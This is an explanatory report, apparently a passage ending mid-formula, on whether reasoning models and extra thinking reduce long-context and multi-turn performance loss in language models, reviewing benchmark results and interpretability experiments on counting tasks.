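# Do reasoning models and extra test-time compute reduce long-context and multi-turn degradation?

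## What are long-context and multi-turn degradation, and why might thinking affect them?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It is well documented that these models tend to do worse on a task when the input around it is long (long-context degradation) and when a user gives them the task bit by bit in conversation instead of all at once (multi-turn degradation). Since 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and do much better on hard mathematics and code. It is less clear whether the extra working reduces these two kinds of degradation or adds to them by making the text even longer.

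### Tokens, the context window and attention

The small pieces, called tokens, are short words or fragments of longer ones. The context window holds everything a model can draw on while it writes: the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, any documents, the model's earlier replies and the answer so far. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page for programmers using its Claude models, compares the window to a "working memory" and gives its size as up to a million tokens, depending on the model.

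To choose the next token, the model uses attention, which gives every earlier token a weight and combines their contents in proportion to those weights. The weights add up to one, so any weight on other tokens in the window leaves less for the ones that matter. The model can therefore use a text poorly even when it fits in the window. Anthropic warns its customers that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows.

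### Two ways to lose performance

Long-context degradation is the fall in performance as the input grows while the task and the relevant facts stay the same. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Given that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 + 46, a model correctly answered that x3 is 146. When the researchers put 25,000 blank spaces between the problem and the question, the model still copied the conditions correctly and even worked out that x2 was 100, but its final response was that it could not answer because the value of x2 was missing.

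So the models did worse even though they could find the facts, and the same held at scale. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, could recite 970 of 1,000 exam questions word for word after the team had padded them to 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. Those models date from 2024. Newer models also do worse on longer inputs, though unevenly. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length, with one model losing nothing.

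How much performance degrades on long inputs depends heavily on the task. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Performance held up fairly well on recall, where the answer appears somewhere in the text, but declined steadily on state tracking, such as following a ball under a cup through thousands of swaps. At the longest inputs, commercial models that were close to perfect on recall often did no better than simple guessing rules on state-tracking tasks involving cups and coins.

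Multi-turn degradation is the fall in performance when the same information arrives over several turns of conversation instead of all at once. The standard test comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), which splits complete instructions into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. In the sharded version, a simulated user first asks how long Jay will take, then gives the rate, then the target, and finally the melting. A model that answers before the last message will give three hours instead of the correct five, and that wrong answer will still be in the conversation when the missing information arrives.

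Laban and Hayashi compared three conditions. In FULL, the model gets the whole instruction at once. In CONCAT, it gets the instruction reworded as a list of pieces in one message, and in SHARDED, it gets those pieces over several turns. CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores, so the rewording lowered scores only slightly. SHARDED scores fell by an average of 39%.

This seems to be different from long-context degradation, even though conversations can get long. Only one of the six tasks, a summary of about twenty documents, had long inputs, and in a side experiment two models became less reliable even when the instruction was split into only two pieces.

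Li, Li and colleagues (2026, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*) reran the test on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, with replies capped at 1,000 tokens. Seven such replies total at most 7,000 tokens, a small fraction of a modern context window, yet all five models still lost between 13.7 and 22.4 points out of 100.

The same team then replayed finished conversations with the model's earlier replies blanked out. On 264 conversations, putting the single word "Acknowledged" in place of each reply raised the final score by 6.9 points. Repeating the word until the filler was as long as the original reply raised it by 6.8. What the replies contained did the harm, then, and their bulk hardly mattered. (The match was by words and not by tokens, so it is approximate. Blanking is no cure either: across all 2,973 conversations the gain was only 2.7 points, and coding tasks got worse.)

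Length can still contribute to multi-turn degradation. *FronTalk* (2026) covers web-development conversations that can exceed 100,000 tokens. Claude 4 Sonnet's pass rate was 42.0% with the context cut to 30,000 tokens and 47.8% with it cut to 10,000, compared with 76.1% in a single turn. The shorter limit presumably also removes some useful material, so these figures only roughly separate the effect of length from the effect of multiple turns.

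### How a reasoning model works

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought, called the reasoning trace, before its answer. Developers train it to do this mainly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the choices that led to correct answers more likely. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, describe behaviors associated with this training: backtracking, expressing uncertainty and checking a result after reaching it.

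Many models can respond with or without a trace. In the notation of *HyperThink* (2026), a model in non-thinking mode draws its response r from p(r | q), where q is the query. In thinking mode, it first draws a trace c from p(c | q) and then a response from p(r | q, c). The two modes can use the same weights and differ only in the text that precedes the response. A response in non-thinking mode may still contain step-by-step reasoning.

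Developers also offer finer controls. OpenAI lets users choose an effort level from "none" to "max". Google Cloud's *Thinking* describes a token budget for the older Gemini 2.5 models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the budget can be up to 24,576 tokens, and setting it to zero turns thinking off. Later Gemini models use levels instead. All of these settings vary test-time compute, the computation a model uses when answering rather than during training.

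The reasoning trace takes up space in the context window even when the user never sees it. If the input is 10,000 tokens and the trace is 30,000, the model begins its trace with 10,000 tokens in context and begins its answer with 40,000, three quarters of which it wrote itself. Traces of this length are ordinary. OpenAI gives a range from a few hundred reasoning tokens to tens of thousands, and Rodionov and colleagues measured an average of 28,771 for one open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on olympiad mathematics.

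Many systems delete old traces between turns, including Anthropic's older models and, by default, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6. Newer systems often keep them. For example, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes recent Claude models that keep earlier traces in context if the programmer's software sends them back.

### Reasons to expect help and reasons to expect harm

Thinking gives the model a chance to go back over the input and copy what matters. Facts that were 100,000 tokens away are then only a few hundred tokens away when the answer begins. Du and colleagues tested something similar by having GPT-4o recite the relevant evidence and then solve the problem from the recitation. This raised its scores on RULER, a set of artificial long-input tasks, by up to 4%. However, their method put the recitation in a new, short prompt. A thinking trace is added to the long input instead, so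 it may deliver only part of that benefit.

Working step by step is a second source of help, and probably the larger one for tasks like the cups. A reasoning trace lets the model write down where each ball is after every swap and read the answer from the last line, instead of having to compute the final position within a few answer tokens. The model can also check its work and notice that it skipped a swap, or that the user has not yet said whether snowballs melt.

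Thinking could also make degradation worse, because a reasoning trace adds to the context. If extra tokens damage an answer, there is no obvious reason why the model's own tokens would not. A long trace also has more room for unfounded assumptions. Laban and Hayashi found that the two reasoning models in their test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, gave replies 33% longer on average than the other models did. Longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which the model could later confuse with what the user had asked for. Deleting the trace between turns does not help much if an assumption has already reached the visible reply.

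A simpler failure is running out of tokens. In one example from Yen and colleagues, a Qwen 3.5 model listed cup swaps one after another until it used up its token budget, and it never gave an answer. In another of their examples, GPT-OSS-120B concluded from two cases in a long table of market data that the answer was always the last number in the row, and it ignored the remaining evidence.

### How the verdict depends on the measure

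Suppose, hypothetically, that someone tests a model on short and long inputs, first without thinking and then with it.

| | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Score on short input | 80% | 95% |
| Score on long input | 40% | 60% |
| Absolute drop | 40 points | 35 points |
| Retention | 50% | 63% |
| Errors | 20% to 60% (3 times) | 5% to 40% (8 times) |

Thinking raises the score at both lengths, but whether it reduces the degradation depends on the measure. With thinking, the absolute drop (short score minus long score) is slightly smaller, and retention (long score divided by short score) is clearly better. However, the growth in errors (long error rate divided by short error rate) is far worse. A user who had come to rely on the thinking model would see mistakes become eight times as common at the longer length.

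Each measure is biased by a model's starting score. The absolute drop can make weak models look more robust than they are, because a model that starts at 20 cannot lose 40 points. Laban and Hayashi note this about the small models in their test, and it may also partly explain a result in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), where the strongest of several document-search methods had the largest absolute loss in conversation. Retention corrects for a low start but favors high scorers, since a fall from 95 to 85 lowers the ratio only slightly. Growth in errors makes models that start near perfection look worse, because going from 1% errors to 4% is a fourfold increase but a loss of only three points.

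The measures also disagree on real results. In *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-8B's score fell from 72% at the first turn to 6% at the tenth, and the larger gpt-oss-120b's fell from 93% to 40%. The larger model lost fewer points (53 against 66) and kept more of its initial score (43% against 8%), but its error rate grew by a factor of 8.6, against 3.4 for the smaller model. The paper's conclusion that higher capability "lifts the entire curve but does not flatten it" fits the growth in errors but somewhat understates the larger model's advantage on the other two measures. Constraints accumulate over the turns in this test, so part of the fall reflects a harder task.

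In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from real patients' questions, GPT-5 degraded more than GPT-4o by all three measures. GPT-5's score fell 16.2 points after the first turn, from 75.2 to 59.0, while GPT-4o's fell 8.0, from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5 still scored higher at both points. Anyone choosing a model should look first at its score under the conditions they expect to meet; the measures of loss show only how length or turns affected that score. It is safest to have all four raw scores, and a claim that thinking reduces degradation is well supported only when the three measures agree.

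### Comparing two models, or one model with itself

Much of the early evidence comes from comparing different models. Laban and Hayashi compared o3 and DeepSeek-R1 with thirteen other models and found similar losses in performance. They concluded that extra test-time compute does not, on its own, help a model handle instructions given in pieces. But o3 differs from GPT-4o in much more than its reasoning trace. The models may also differ in their training data, amount of training on long inputs and conversations, and usual reply length, and any of these differences could hide a benefit of thinking or create the appearance of one.

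Switching thinking on and off in one model removes most of these differences. The weights stay the same, so a change in the score comes from the switch. The test needs four scores, with thinking on and off at each input length. In the hypothetical table, thinking added 15 points on the short input and 20 on the long one, so it reduced the drop between them by 5 points. If it had added 15 points at both lengths, the scores would have risen but the drop would have stayed the same.

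*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) uses this design for most of its 12 comparisons, in which models count items in long passages. For two model families, GLM and Ministral, it has to compare separate checkpoints (separately saved sets of weights). Yen and colleagues also compare checkpoints, and they found that some thinking models did worse than the base models they were trained from. This is closer to a fair test than comparing unrelated models, but the later training changed more than whether the models think.

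Even the on/off comparison has weaknesses. Google Cloud notes that a Gemini answer may still show reasoning-style text with thinking off, so the "off" condition can contain some thinking, which would make the benefit look smaller than it is. The comparison also cannot isolate the effects of reinforcement learning, because they are present in both modes. It is also becoming harder to run on the strongest systems. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects the "none" setting and the lowest level for Gemini 4 Argon is "low", so researchers can only compare different amounts of thinking on these models.

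## Do models answer questions about long inputs better when they think first?

Models mostly answer questions about long inputs better when they think first. In the largest comparison, which covers models from 2024 and 2025, all eleven models that can run with or without thinking scored higher with it, by 8 to 16 points on a 100-point scale. It is much less clear whether thinking also slows the decline in scores as inputs get longer, because most benchmarks give one average over all lengths, and developers usually publish scores for their best models only at high thinking effort.

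### Questions about whole documents

The comparison comes from *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 1,500 questions about real documents in English and Chinese, including news, law, fiction, code and chat logs. There are 250 questions at each of six lengths from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, spread evenly over 25 kinds of task. Some tasks require only one passage, such as the line of a paper that gives its subject categories. Others require the whole text, such as putting the nine shuffled parts of a story in order, listing the articles that conflict between two documents, or finding every misspelled word.

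Five strong models drafted the questions, and human annotators chose among the drafts and corrected them. In an audit of 300 questions, 97.3% of the reference answers were fully correct. Many tasks give partial credit. Each score below is an average over three runs.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.67 | 67.82 | 16.15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.39 | 66.22 | 14.83 |
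| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.07 | 69.87 | 13.80 |
| GLM-4.5 | 43.04 | 55.48 | 12.44 |
| GLM-4.6 | 45.85 | 58.21 | 12.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.92 | 67.41 | 11.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.41 | 44.34 | 10.93 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.28 | 51.12 | 10.84 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.11 | 47.14 | 10.03 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.26 | 40.82 | 9.56 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51.45 | 59.66 | 8.21 |

The two best scores overall went to models that Chen and colleagues ran only with thinking: Gemini 2.5 Pro (73.42) and GPT-5 (72.61).

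The gains from thinking are large compared with the effect of model size. Qwen3-4B with thinking (40.82) scored about the same as Qwen3-32B without it (40.28), although the 32B model is eight times as big. With thinking on in both, the 32B model led by 10 points.

With thinking off, the prompt required the model to answer immediately "without any additional content", and the output limit was 1,000 tokens. The gains therefore come from comparing thinking with no written reasoning at all. In ordinary use, where the visible reply can also contain reasoning, turning thinking on would probably help less than the table suggests.

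On the other hand, models with context windows of 128,000 tokens could generally write only 8,000 tokens with thinking on, while most of the others could write 32,000. Chen and colleagues gave MiniMax-M2, a thinking-only model, the larger limit because it went far past 8,000 tokens in 538 of 4,500 runs. The Qwen3 models in the table, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all had the smaller limit. If it cut off some of their reasoning traces, their measured gains from thinking are too low.

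### Telling a model to think and training it to think

The benchmark also includes 23 instruct models, which are trained to follow instructions but have no separate thinking mode. Chen and colleagues ran each model twice, once with the answer-only prompt and once with a prompt to think step by step before answering. The step-by-step prompt often changed scores little. Llama-3.1-405B gained 0.59 points, Gemma-3-12B lost 0.24 and Llama-3.1-8B lost 1.03. Five of the 23 models did worse when told to think, and all five have 12 billion parameters or fewer.

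For these models, some effects within subgroups were larger than the averages. Llama-3.1-405B gained 2.4 points on English documents and lost 1.3 on Chinese ones. GPT-4o gained 2.8 points overall, but it gained 12.5 on the easiest questions and lost 3.5 and 1.9 on the two hardest groups. Prompting a model like GPT-4o to think seems to help mainly with questions that are already fairly easy for it.

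Chen and colleagues conclude that thinking helps mainly when it is native, meaning the developer trained the model to do it. Their results for four newer Qwen models, each of which has an instruct version and a separately trained thinking version, complicate this conclusion.

| Model family (2507 and Next releases) | Instruct, answer only | Instruct, told to think | Thinking model |
|---|---|---|---|
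| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 52.51 | 63.77 | 66.97 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 51.54 | 60.76 | 63.95 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 43.84 | 54.52 | 59.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.78 | 45.68 | 50.10 |

Here the prompt alone added between 8.9 and 11.3 points, about as much as the switch added for the older Qwen3 models. The thinking versions scored only another 3 to 5 points higher, so the prompt closed at least two thirds of the score gap between answering immediately and using a trained thinking model.

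The most likely explanation is that recent instruct models, even those without a thinking mode, were trained on a lot of worked reasoning, which makes them more like reasoning models. A short prompt is enough to make them reason step by step. Llama-3.1 and Gemma-3 were probably trained on less worked reasoning. So the finding that models not trained to reason gain little from thinking seems right for older and smaller models, but the label "instruct" doesn't reliably identify those models.

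### Harder questions

Thinking helped most on moderate questions and least on extreme ones, the hardest group. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 13.3 points on easy questions, 18.4 on moderate ones, 14.3 on hard ones and 3.1 on extreme ones. Claude 4 Sonnet's gains also peaked on moderate questions, at 22.6 points, and fell to 4.1 on extreme ones. Chen and colleagues interpret the small gains on extreme questions as a sign of diminishing returns.

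The small gain on extreme questions partly follows from how they are defined. A question counts as extreme if at most one of five strong models answered it correctly. All five models can think, and Claude 4 Sonnet was one of them, so a question that thinking could easily solve would have been placed in another group.

### Does thinking slow the decline?

LongBench Pro tests models at six input lengths, with and without thinking. However, Chen and colleagues report scores by length only for thinking runs and compare the two modes only on average scores, so their results don't show how the effect of thinking changes with length. With thinking on, most of the models they plotted did worse as the documents got longer. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 74.50 at 8,000 tokens and 71.77 at 256,000, keeping 96% of its score. There is no score for the same model without thinking, so its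 steadiness could come from thinking, from training on long inputs, or from something else.

The way the team chose questions may also have flattened the curve. Annotators normally discarded a question if all five drafting models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, got it right. If short documents produce more of these easy questions, the filter removes more questions at short lengths, and the remaining ones are unusually hard for their length. The documents and questions also differ between lengths, so this is a less controlled test of long-context degradation than padding a fixed question with filler.

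Scores by length with thinking off are available for one model, GLM-4.6. They fell from 53.98 at 8,000 tokens to 34.14 at 256,000, so the model kept 63% of its short-input score. Part of this drop occurred because the team cut the longest documents to about 120,000 tokens by removing the middle. When they allowed 190,000 tokens instead, the score at the longest length fell to 2.55. With thinking on, GLM-4.6 averaged 12.36 points more across all lengths, but that average doesn't show whether the gain was larger on short or long documents.

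Even if thinking raised scores equally at every length, the three measures would give conflicting results on whether it reduced degradation. If it added exactly 12.36 points at both the shortest and longest lengths, GLM-4.6's absolute drop would stay at 19.84 points and its retention would rise from 63% to 70%, but the factor by which its errors grow would worsen from 1.43 to 1.59.

Fewer tests compare the same model with and without thinking at several input lengths, and those tests are narrower. In the counting experiments of *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, for example, thinking raised accuracy on large counts, but accuracy with thinking still fell as the passages got longer.

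### Finding what is missing

Thinking helped less, on average, when the task was to notice an omission. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a text and a copy with about a tenth of its elements removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). They were short by the standards of this field, averaging 5,000 tokens for the two versions together.

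Two of the models ran in both modes. The scores are F1, which falls when a model misses a removed line or lists a line that is still there.

| Model | Thinking | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 79.3 | 85.2 | 26.2 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 | 66.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |

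The two models gained 7.6 and 2.7 points on average, or about 5 points across both. Fu and colleagues give the improvement as 7.9%, which matches the relative increase in the models' combined score. Thinking first used around 8,000 extra tokens per question, nearly three times the length of the average original document.

The effect of thinking varies a lot by type of text. On number sequences, thinking removed more than two thirds of Gemini's shortfall from a perfect score and more than half of Claude's, so "modest" slightly understates the gain there. On code changes, both models stayed at 40 or below, and on poems Claude did slightly worse with thinking than without.

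Thinking only partly solves this, even though a model could in principle check each line of the original against the copy. Fu and colleagues suspect that models try something like this, because reasoning traces were often several times as long as the document, with Gemini's averaging 5.7 times. But the model has to find the matching place in the copy at every step, and a removed line leaves no token there for attention to pick out.

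A further experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers put a visible placeholder wherever they had removed something, scores rose by 35.7% on average across three models, far more than with thinking. When they instead inserted foreign lines into poems, the same models scored about 99.5%. The difficulty therefore seems to come from the gap itself. For tasks like checking whether a contract still contains every clause, marking up the text first or comparing the files with ordinary software looks like a better use of effort than a longer reasoning trace.

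Reasoning models also did not reliably beat other models on this test. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 30.4 and Qwen3-235B with thinking averaged 23.1, while GPT-4.1, which does not produce a reasoning trace, scored 49.3. These models were trained differently, so the comparison does not show that thinking hurt DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-235B.

AbsenceBench also leaves the question about length open, because Fu and colleagues did not compare scores with and without thinking in their analysis of length. They found that scores on poems fell clearly as length increased, even below 5,000 tokens, while the relationship was weak for numbers and code.

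### Finding and connecting facts in very long inputs

Thinking has little room to improve how well models find a single distinctive fact in a long input. Fu and colleagues report that Mixtral-8x7B, an older model without a thinking mode, gets a perfect score on the standard test of this skill at the lengths used in AbsenceBench. Its average on AbsenceBench is only 14.7. Developers of frontier models have therefore moved to tests that include several similar facts or require the model to connect facts.

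MRCR is a test of the first kind. The input is a long conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, for example for a poem on one subject, and the model must reproduce one particular response, such as the third. In the version with eight of these responses, or "needles", the seven wrong ones are strong distractors. GraphWalks is a test of the second kind. Its input is a long list of links between nodes in a network. In the harder task, breadth-first search (BFS), the model must name the nodes a given number of links away from a starting node. In the easier "parents" task, it must name only the nodes that link directly to a given node.

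| Model and date of score | Test | Shorter input | Longer input | Absolute drop | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, September 2026 | MRCR, 8 needles | 91.5 | 73.8 | 17.7 | 81% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | MRCR, 8 needles | 100.0 | 96.3 | 3.7 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | GraphWalks BFS | 85.9 | 68.1 | 17.8 | 79% |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | GraphWalks BFS | 91.1 | 79.4 | 11.7 | 87% |

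The MRCR scores come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model, and are for inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens compared with 512,000 to a million. The GraphWalks scores are for inputs of 256,000 tokens compared with a million. They come from Anthropic's June system card, a document of test results published with a new model, and also appear on Agentpedia, a reference site for developers. On the easier parents task at a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 and Opus 4.8 scored 83.3.

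These are very good results at lengths where models from a year or two earlier could barely function. In his blog post *GPT-6 Astra*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) commented that OpenAI "may have vanquished" a long-standing problem with long inputs. That seems fair for retrieval among similar items, but it does not extend to every long-input task, since Yen and colleagues found that commercial models with near-perfect recall could still fail at tracking swapped cups.

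These scores are weak evidence about whether thinking helps, though, because neither OpenAI's results nor the Mythos 5 results include a run with thinking off. OpenAI publishes the best result "at any effort", and the Mythos 5 results used the maximum effort, according to jc-aiwiki, another secondary site. GPT-6 Astra declines less than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models differ in training as well as in how they think.

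Some evidence suggests that maximum thinking alone is not enough for good performance on long inputs. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.7% on GraphWalks BFS with inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 80.0%. According to *Section 6*, a web summary of the April system card, Anthropic ran these tests at maximum effort by default. If both models ran that way, the 41-point gap must come largely from other differences between them, such as model size or training on long inputs.

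Pure long-input tests have become less prominent for the newest models. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) contains no dedicated long-context test. In Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the only test under "Long context" is ProgramBench. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, combines nine tests in the index it used for *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. None is labeled as a long-context test, although Artificial Analysis runs a separate one on medical documents. Most of the nine involve extended work on code, documents or business tasks. Inputs in such work can become very long, but their length depends on what the model does, so it is difficult to separate the effect of length from the difficulty of the task.

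## Can thinking make up for weak attention over a long input?

Thinking can make up for weak attention over a long input as long as each step of the reasoning trace can find the text it needs. If no step can, a longer trace adds little. Two papers report findings that seem to conflict. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Liang Twist Shan and three colleagues found that thinking raised accuracy on a counting task by 28 to 63 percentage points. In *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the gain from thinking disappeared as inputs grew, and they argue from the mathematics of attention that this should be expected. Both groups also measured what happened inside the models, which provides more evidence about causes than benchmark scores do.

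### Counting records in a long text

Shan and colleagues inserted between 1 and 20 short records into essays by Paul Graham, such as "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86." The model had to count the records. Passages ran from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, with 30 passages for each combination of count and length. The team tested 12 groups of open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. In non-thinking mode, the model had to reply with only the total.

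Average accuracy rose with thinking in every group. The smallest gain was 28 points, for the Ministral pair (50.1% to 78.1%), and the largest was 63, for Qwen3-14B (35.5% to 98.6%). Much of this gain is mostly unrelated to input length. Even in 1,000-token passages, median accuracy without thinking fell from 100% for 3 records to 30% for 10 and 0% for 20.

The team ran both modes at every length, so their results also help show whether thinking slows the decline. The scores below are for four of the smaller models on passages with five records.

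| Model | Thinking | 1,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens | Absolute drop | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | Off | 36.7 | 33.3 | 3.4 | 91% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | On | 100.0 | 43.3 | 56.7 | 43% |
| Nemotron Nano v2-9B | Off | 40.0 | 3.3 | 36.7 | 8% |
| Nemotron Nano v2-9B | On | 100.0 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33% |
| Nemotron Nano 3-4B | Off | 46.7 | 13.3 | 33.4 | 28% |
| Nemotron Nano 3-4B | On | 96.7 | 73.3 | 23.4 | 76% |
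| Ministral-3-8B pair | Off | 73.3 | 16.7 | 56.6 | 23% |
| Ministral-3-8B pair | On | 96.7 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 72% |

Thinking raised every score, but it reduced the absolute drop from short to long passages in only two of the four models. Retention improved in three. For Gemma-4-E4B, thinking added 63 points on the short passages and only 10 on the long ones, so the model's score dropped more with thinking on. Each score is based on 30 passages and could easily be off by ten points or more, but that is not enough to reverse the result for Gemma.

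The team also tested two larger models on passages of up to 100,000 tokens. One can estimate the means for the longer range from the published averages.

| Model | Thinking | Mean, 1,000–20,000 tokens | Mean, 25,000–100,000 tokens | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 48 | 13 | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 98 | 50 | 51% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Off | 55 | 26 | 48% |
| Gemma-4-31B | On | 99 | 78 | 79% |

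Both models kept a larger share of their score with thinking on. The drop in points shrank from about 29 to 21 for Gemma-4-31B but grew from 35 to 48 for Qwen3-32B. With thinking on, both models made almost no errors to begin with, so their errors grew by a much larger factor.

Other factors besides weak attention contributed to Qwen3-32B's fall in accuracy. The inputs were well beyond the 32,768 tokens the model natively supports, and the usual method for extending that range was turned off. The team also capped reasoning traces at 4,096 tokens. With a single record in 100,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B was right 22 times out of 30 without thinking and 14 times out of 30 with it. Twelve of the 16 failures with thinking hit the cap, and nine of those were repeating the same phrases.

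### How a model counts without thinking

Shan and colleagues examined Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on passages of about 10,000 tokens to see why thinking helps so much. These models compute attention with many separate "heads", each assigning its own weights to the earlier text. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads.

Without thinking, the model has to produce the total in one go, and some heads spread their attention over all the records at once as it does so. The team measured how evenly each head did this by calculating the effective number of records it covers, exp(−Σ p_j log p_j), where p_j is the share of the head's record attention that falls on record j. This number is 10 when the head divides its attention equally among ten records and 1 when it looks at only one. By this measure, the 32 Qwen heads that spread their attention most covered 81% of the records on average.

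These heads collect only a rough signal of each record's position. While reading, the model forms an internal state (a long list of numbers) at the end of each record, and that state roughly indicates whether the record was, say, third or fourth. The researchers tested the signal by averaging the states for each of ten positions and then assigning new states to the nearest average. This method was right 46% of the time for Qwen and 40% for Gemma, compared with 10% for guessing.

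The model's internal states separate larger counts less clearly. Just before the model wrote its total, the states for neighboring counts around nine were about eight times harder to tell apart than those around two, measured by the ratio of noise to spacing. This was mostly because the average states for neighboring counts were closer together; increased noise contributed little.

The heads that look at all the records seem to produce the count. Switching off the top 32 of these heads in Qwen changed the count by an average of 54.5% of the true number, compared with 4.0% for randomly chosen heads in the same layers. For six heads in Gemma, the figures were 24.7% and 6.0%.

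### One record at a time

With thinking on, the model lists the records in its trace. The process has three steps that repeat:

1. Just before the model writes the next item, certain heads turn to the next record in the passage. In one Qwen example, about 90% of the attention that a head gave to the ten records went to the next one in line.
2. The model copies the record into the trace, and its internal state changes to reflect the progress so far.
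3. That state guides the search for the following record. When there are no more, the model takes the total from the trace.

The states in the thinking trace are much easier to tell apart. On passages with ten records, the nearest-average method identified the position of a trace item 98% of the time in Qwen3-8B, against 46% for the records in the passage without thinking. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of thinking. The team used only passages for which the thinking trace was correct, complete and numbered, and a state that follows a written "7." will almost certainly encode that it belongs to the seventh item. The two figures also come from different layers of the model.

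The experiments that interfere with the model are more convincing. Switching off the heads that fetch the next record raised the failure rate on the next item by 60 points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, while switching off random heads raised it by 10 and 6.7. (The final total failed every time, but random heads also did a lot of damage there, adding 37 and 57 points, so the next item is the cleaner test.)

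In another experiment, the team used traces without written numbers. They pasted the internal state from one item over the previous item's, for example the sixth over the fifth. If the state tracks progress, the model should then skip the sixth record and continue with the seventh. It did so in 24 of 30 trials with Qwen and 21 of 30 with Gemma, compared with 0 and 2 when the researchers pasted back the item's own state. After a successful skip, it nearly always continued correctly from there. The researchers acknowledge that the pasted state also contains the identity of the sixth city, so the model might be keeping a running count or just finding whatever comes after that city.

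In the last experiment, which matters most for long inputs, the team let the model complete a trace, then erased its internal record of either the original passage entries or the trace. Erasing the record of the passage entries left accuracy unchanged (97% for Qwen, 70% for Gemma), while erasing that of the trace cut it to 1% and 15%. So the trace does bring the evidence closer, and by the time the model answers, it no longer depends on records thousands of tokens back.

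None of this seems to require reinforcement learning. The team trained two tiny models from scratch to count letters in shuffled Shakespeare. The model with a listing step before the answer reached 95% accuracy, while the one without it stalled at 21%, although the team trained each only once. They also found much of the same process in pretrained models when they turned thinking off and asked for a bulleted list. This agrees with LongBench Pro's results on newer instruct models, where a short prompt gave most of the benefit of a trained thinking mode.

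### Why accuracy still falls with length

Fetching records one by one replaces one hard step with many easier ones, each of which can fail. If a model makes N fetches and each fails independently with probability g, they all succeed with probability (1 − g)^N.

With 20 records, an error rate of 1% per fetch gives 82% accuracy, and an error rate of 5% gives 36%. To stay above 95% accuracy, the model can miss no more than about one fetch in 390. With N records and an error rate of g per fetch, the overall error rate is roughly N × g when N × g is small, so any increase in g on longer inputs raises the overall error rate by about N times as much.

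Gemma-4-E4B scored 43.3% on 20,000-token passages with five records, but made no errors when the passages were 1,000 tokens long. By the formula, the 43.3% score implies that about 15% of fetches failed. At that failure rate, the model would get all of 20 records right less than 4% of the time.

Shan and colleagues fitted this model to their results, with one error rate for each length and a small allowance for failures that don't depend on the count. It predicted median accuracy for counts left out of the fit to within 3.6 points on average. That is a good fit for such a simple formula, but the team inferred g from final totals rather than observing the fetches. Errors may also cancel out, for example when a model misses one record and lists another twice.

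The formula also doesn't explain why g rises. In 11 of the 12 groups, an error rate that rises linearly with length fitted better than one that rises with the logarithm of length. But a straight line fitted to passages of up to 20,000 tokens mispredicted accuracy on longer ones by 44 points for Qwen3-32B and 18 for Gemma-4-31B. Good results at 20,000 tokens therefore don't reliably predict results at 100,000.

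### Score dilution

Bansal and colleagues offer a reason for fetches to fail more often on long inputs, which they call score dilution. Before a model produces attention weights, it gives each earlier token a score for how well it matches the current query, an internal description of what the model is looking for. If the target has score z* and the other tokens have scores z_j, the weight on the target is

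e^(z*) / (e^(z*) + Σ e^(z_j)).

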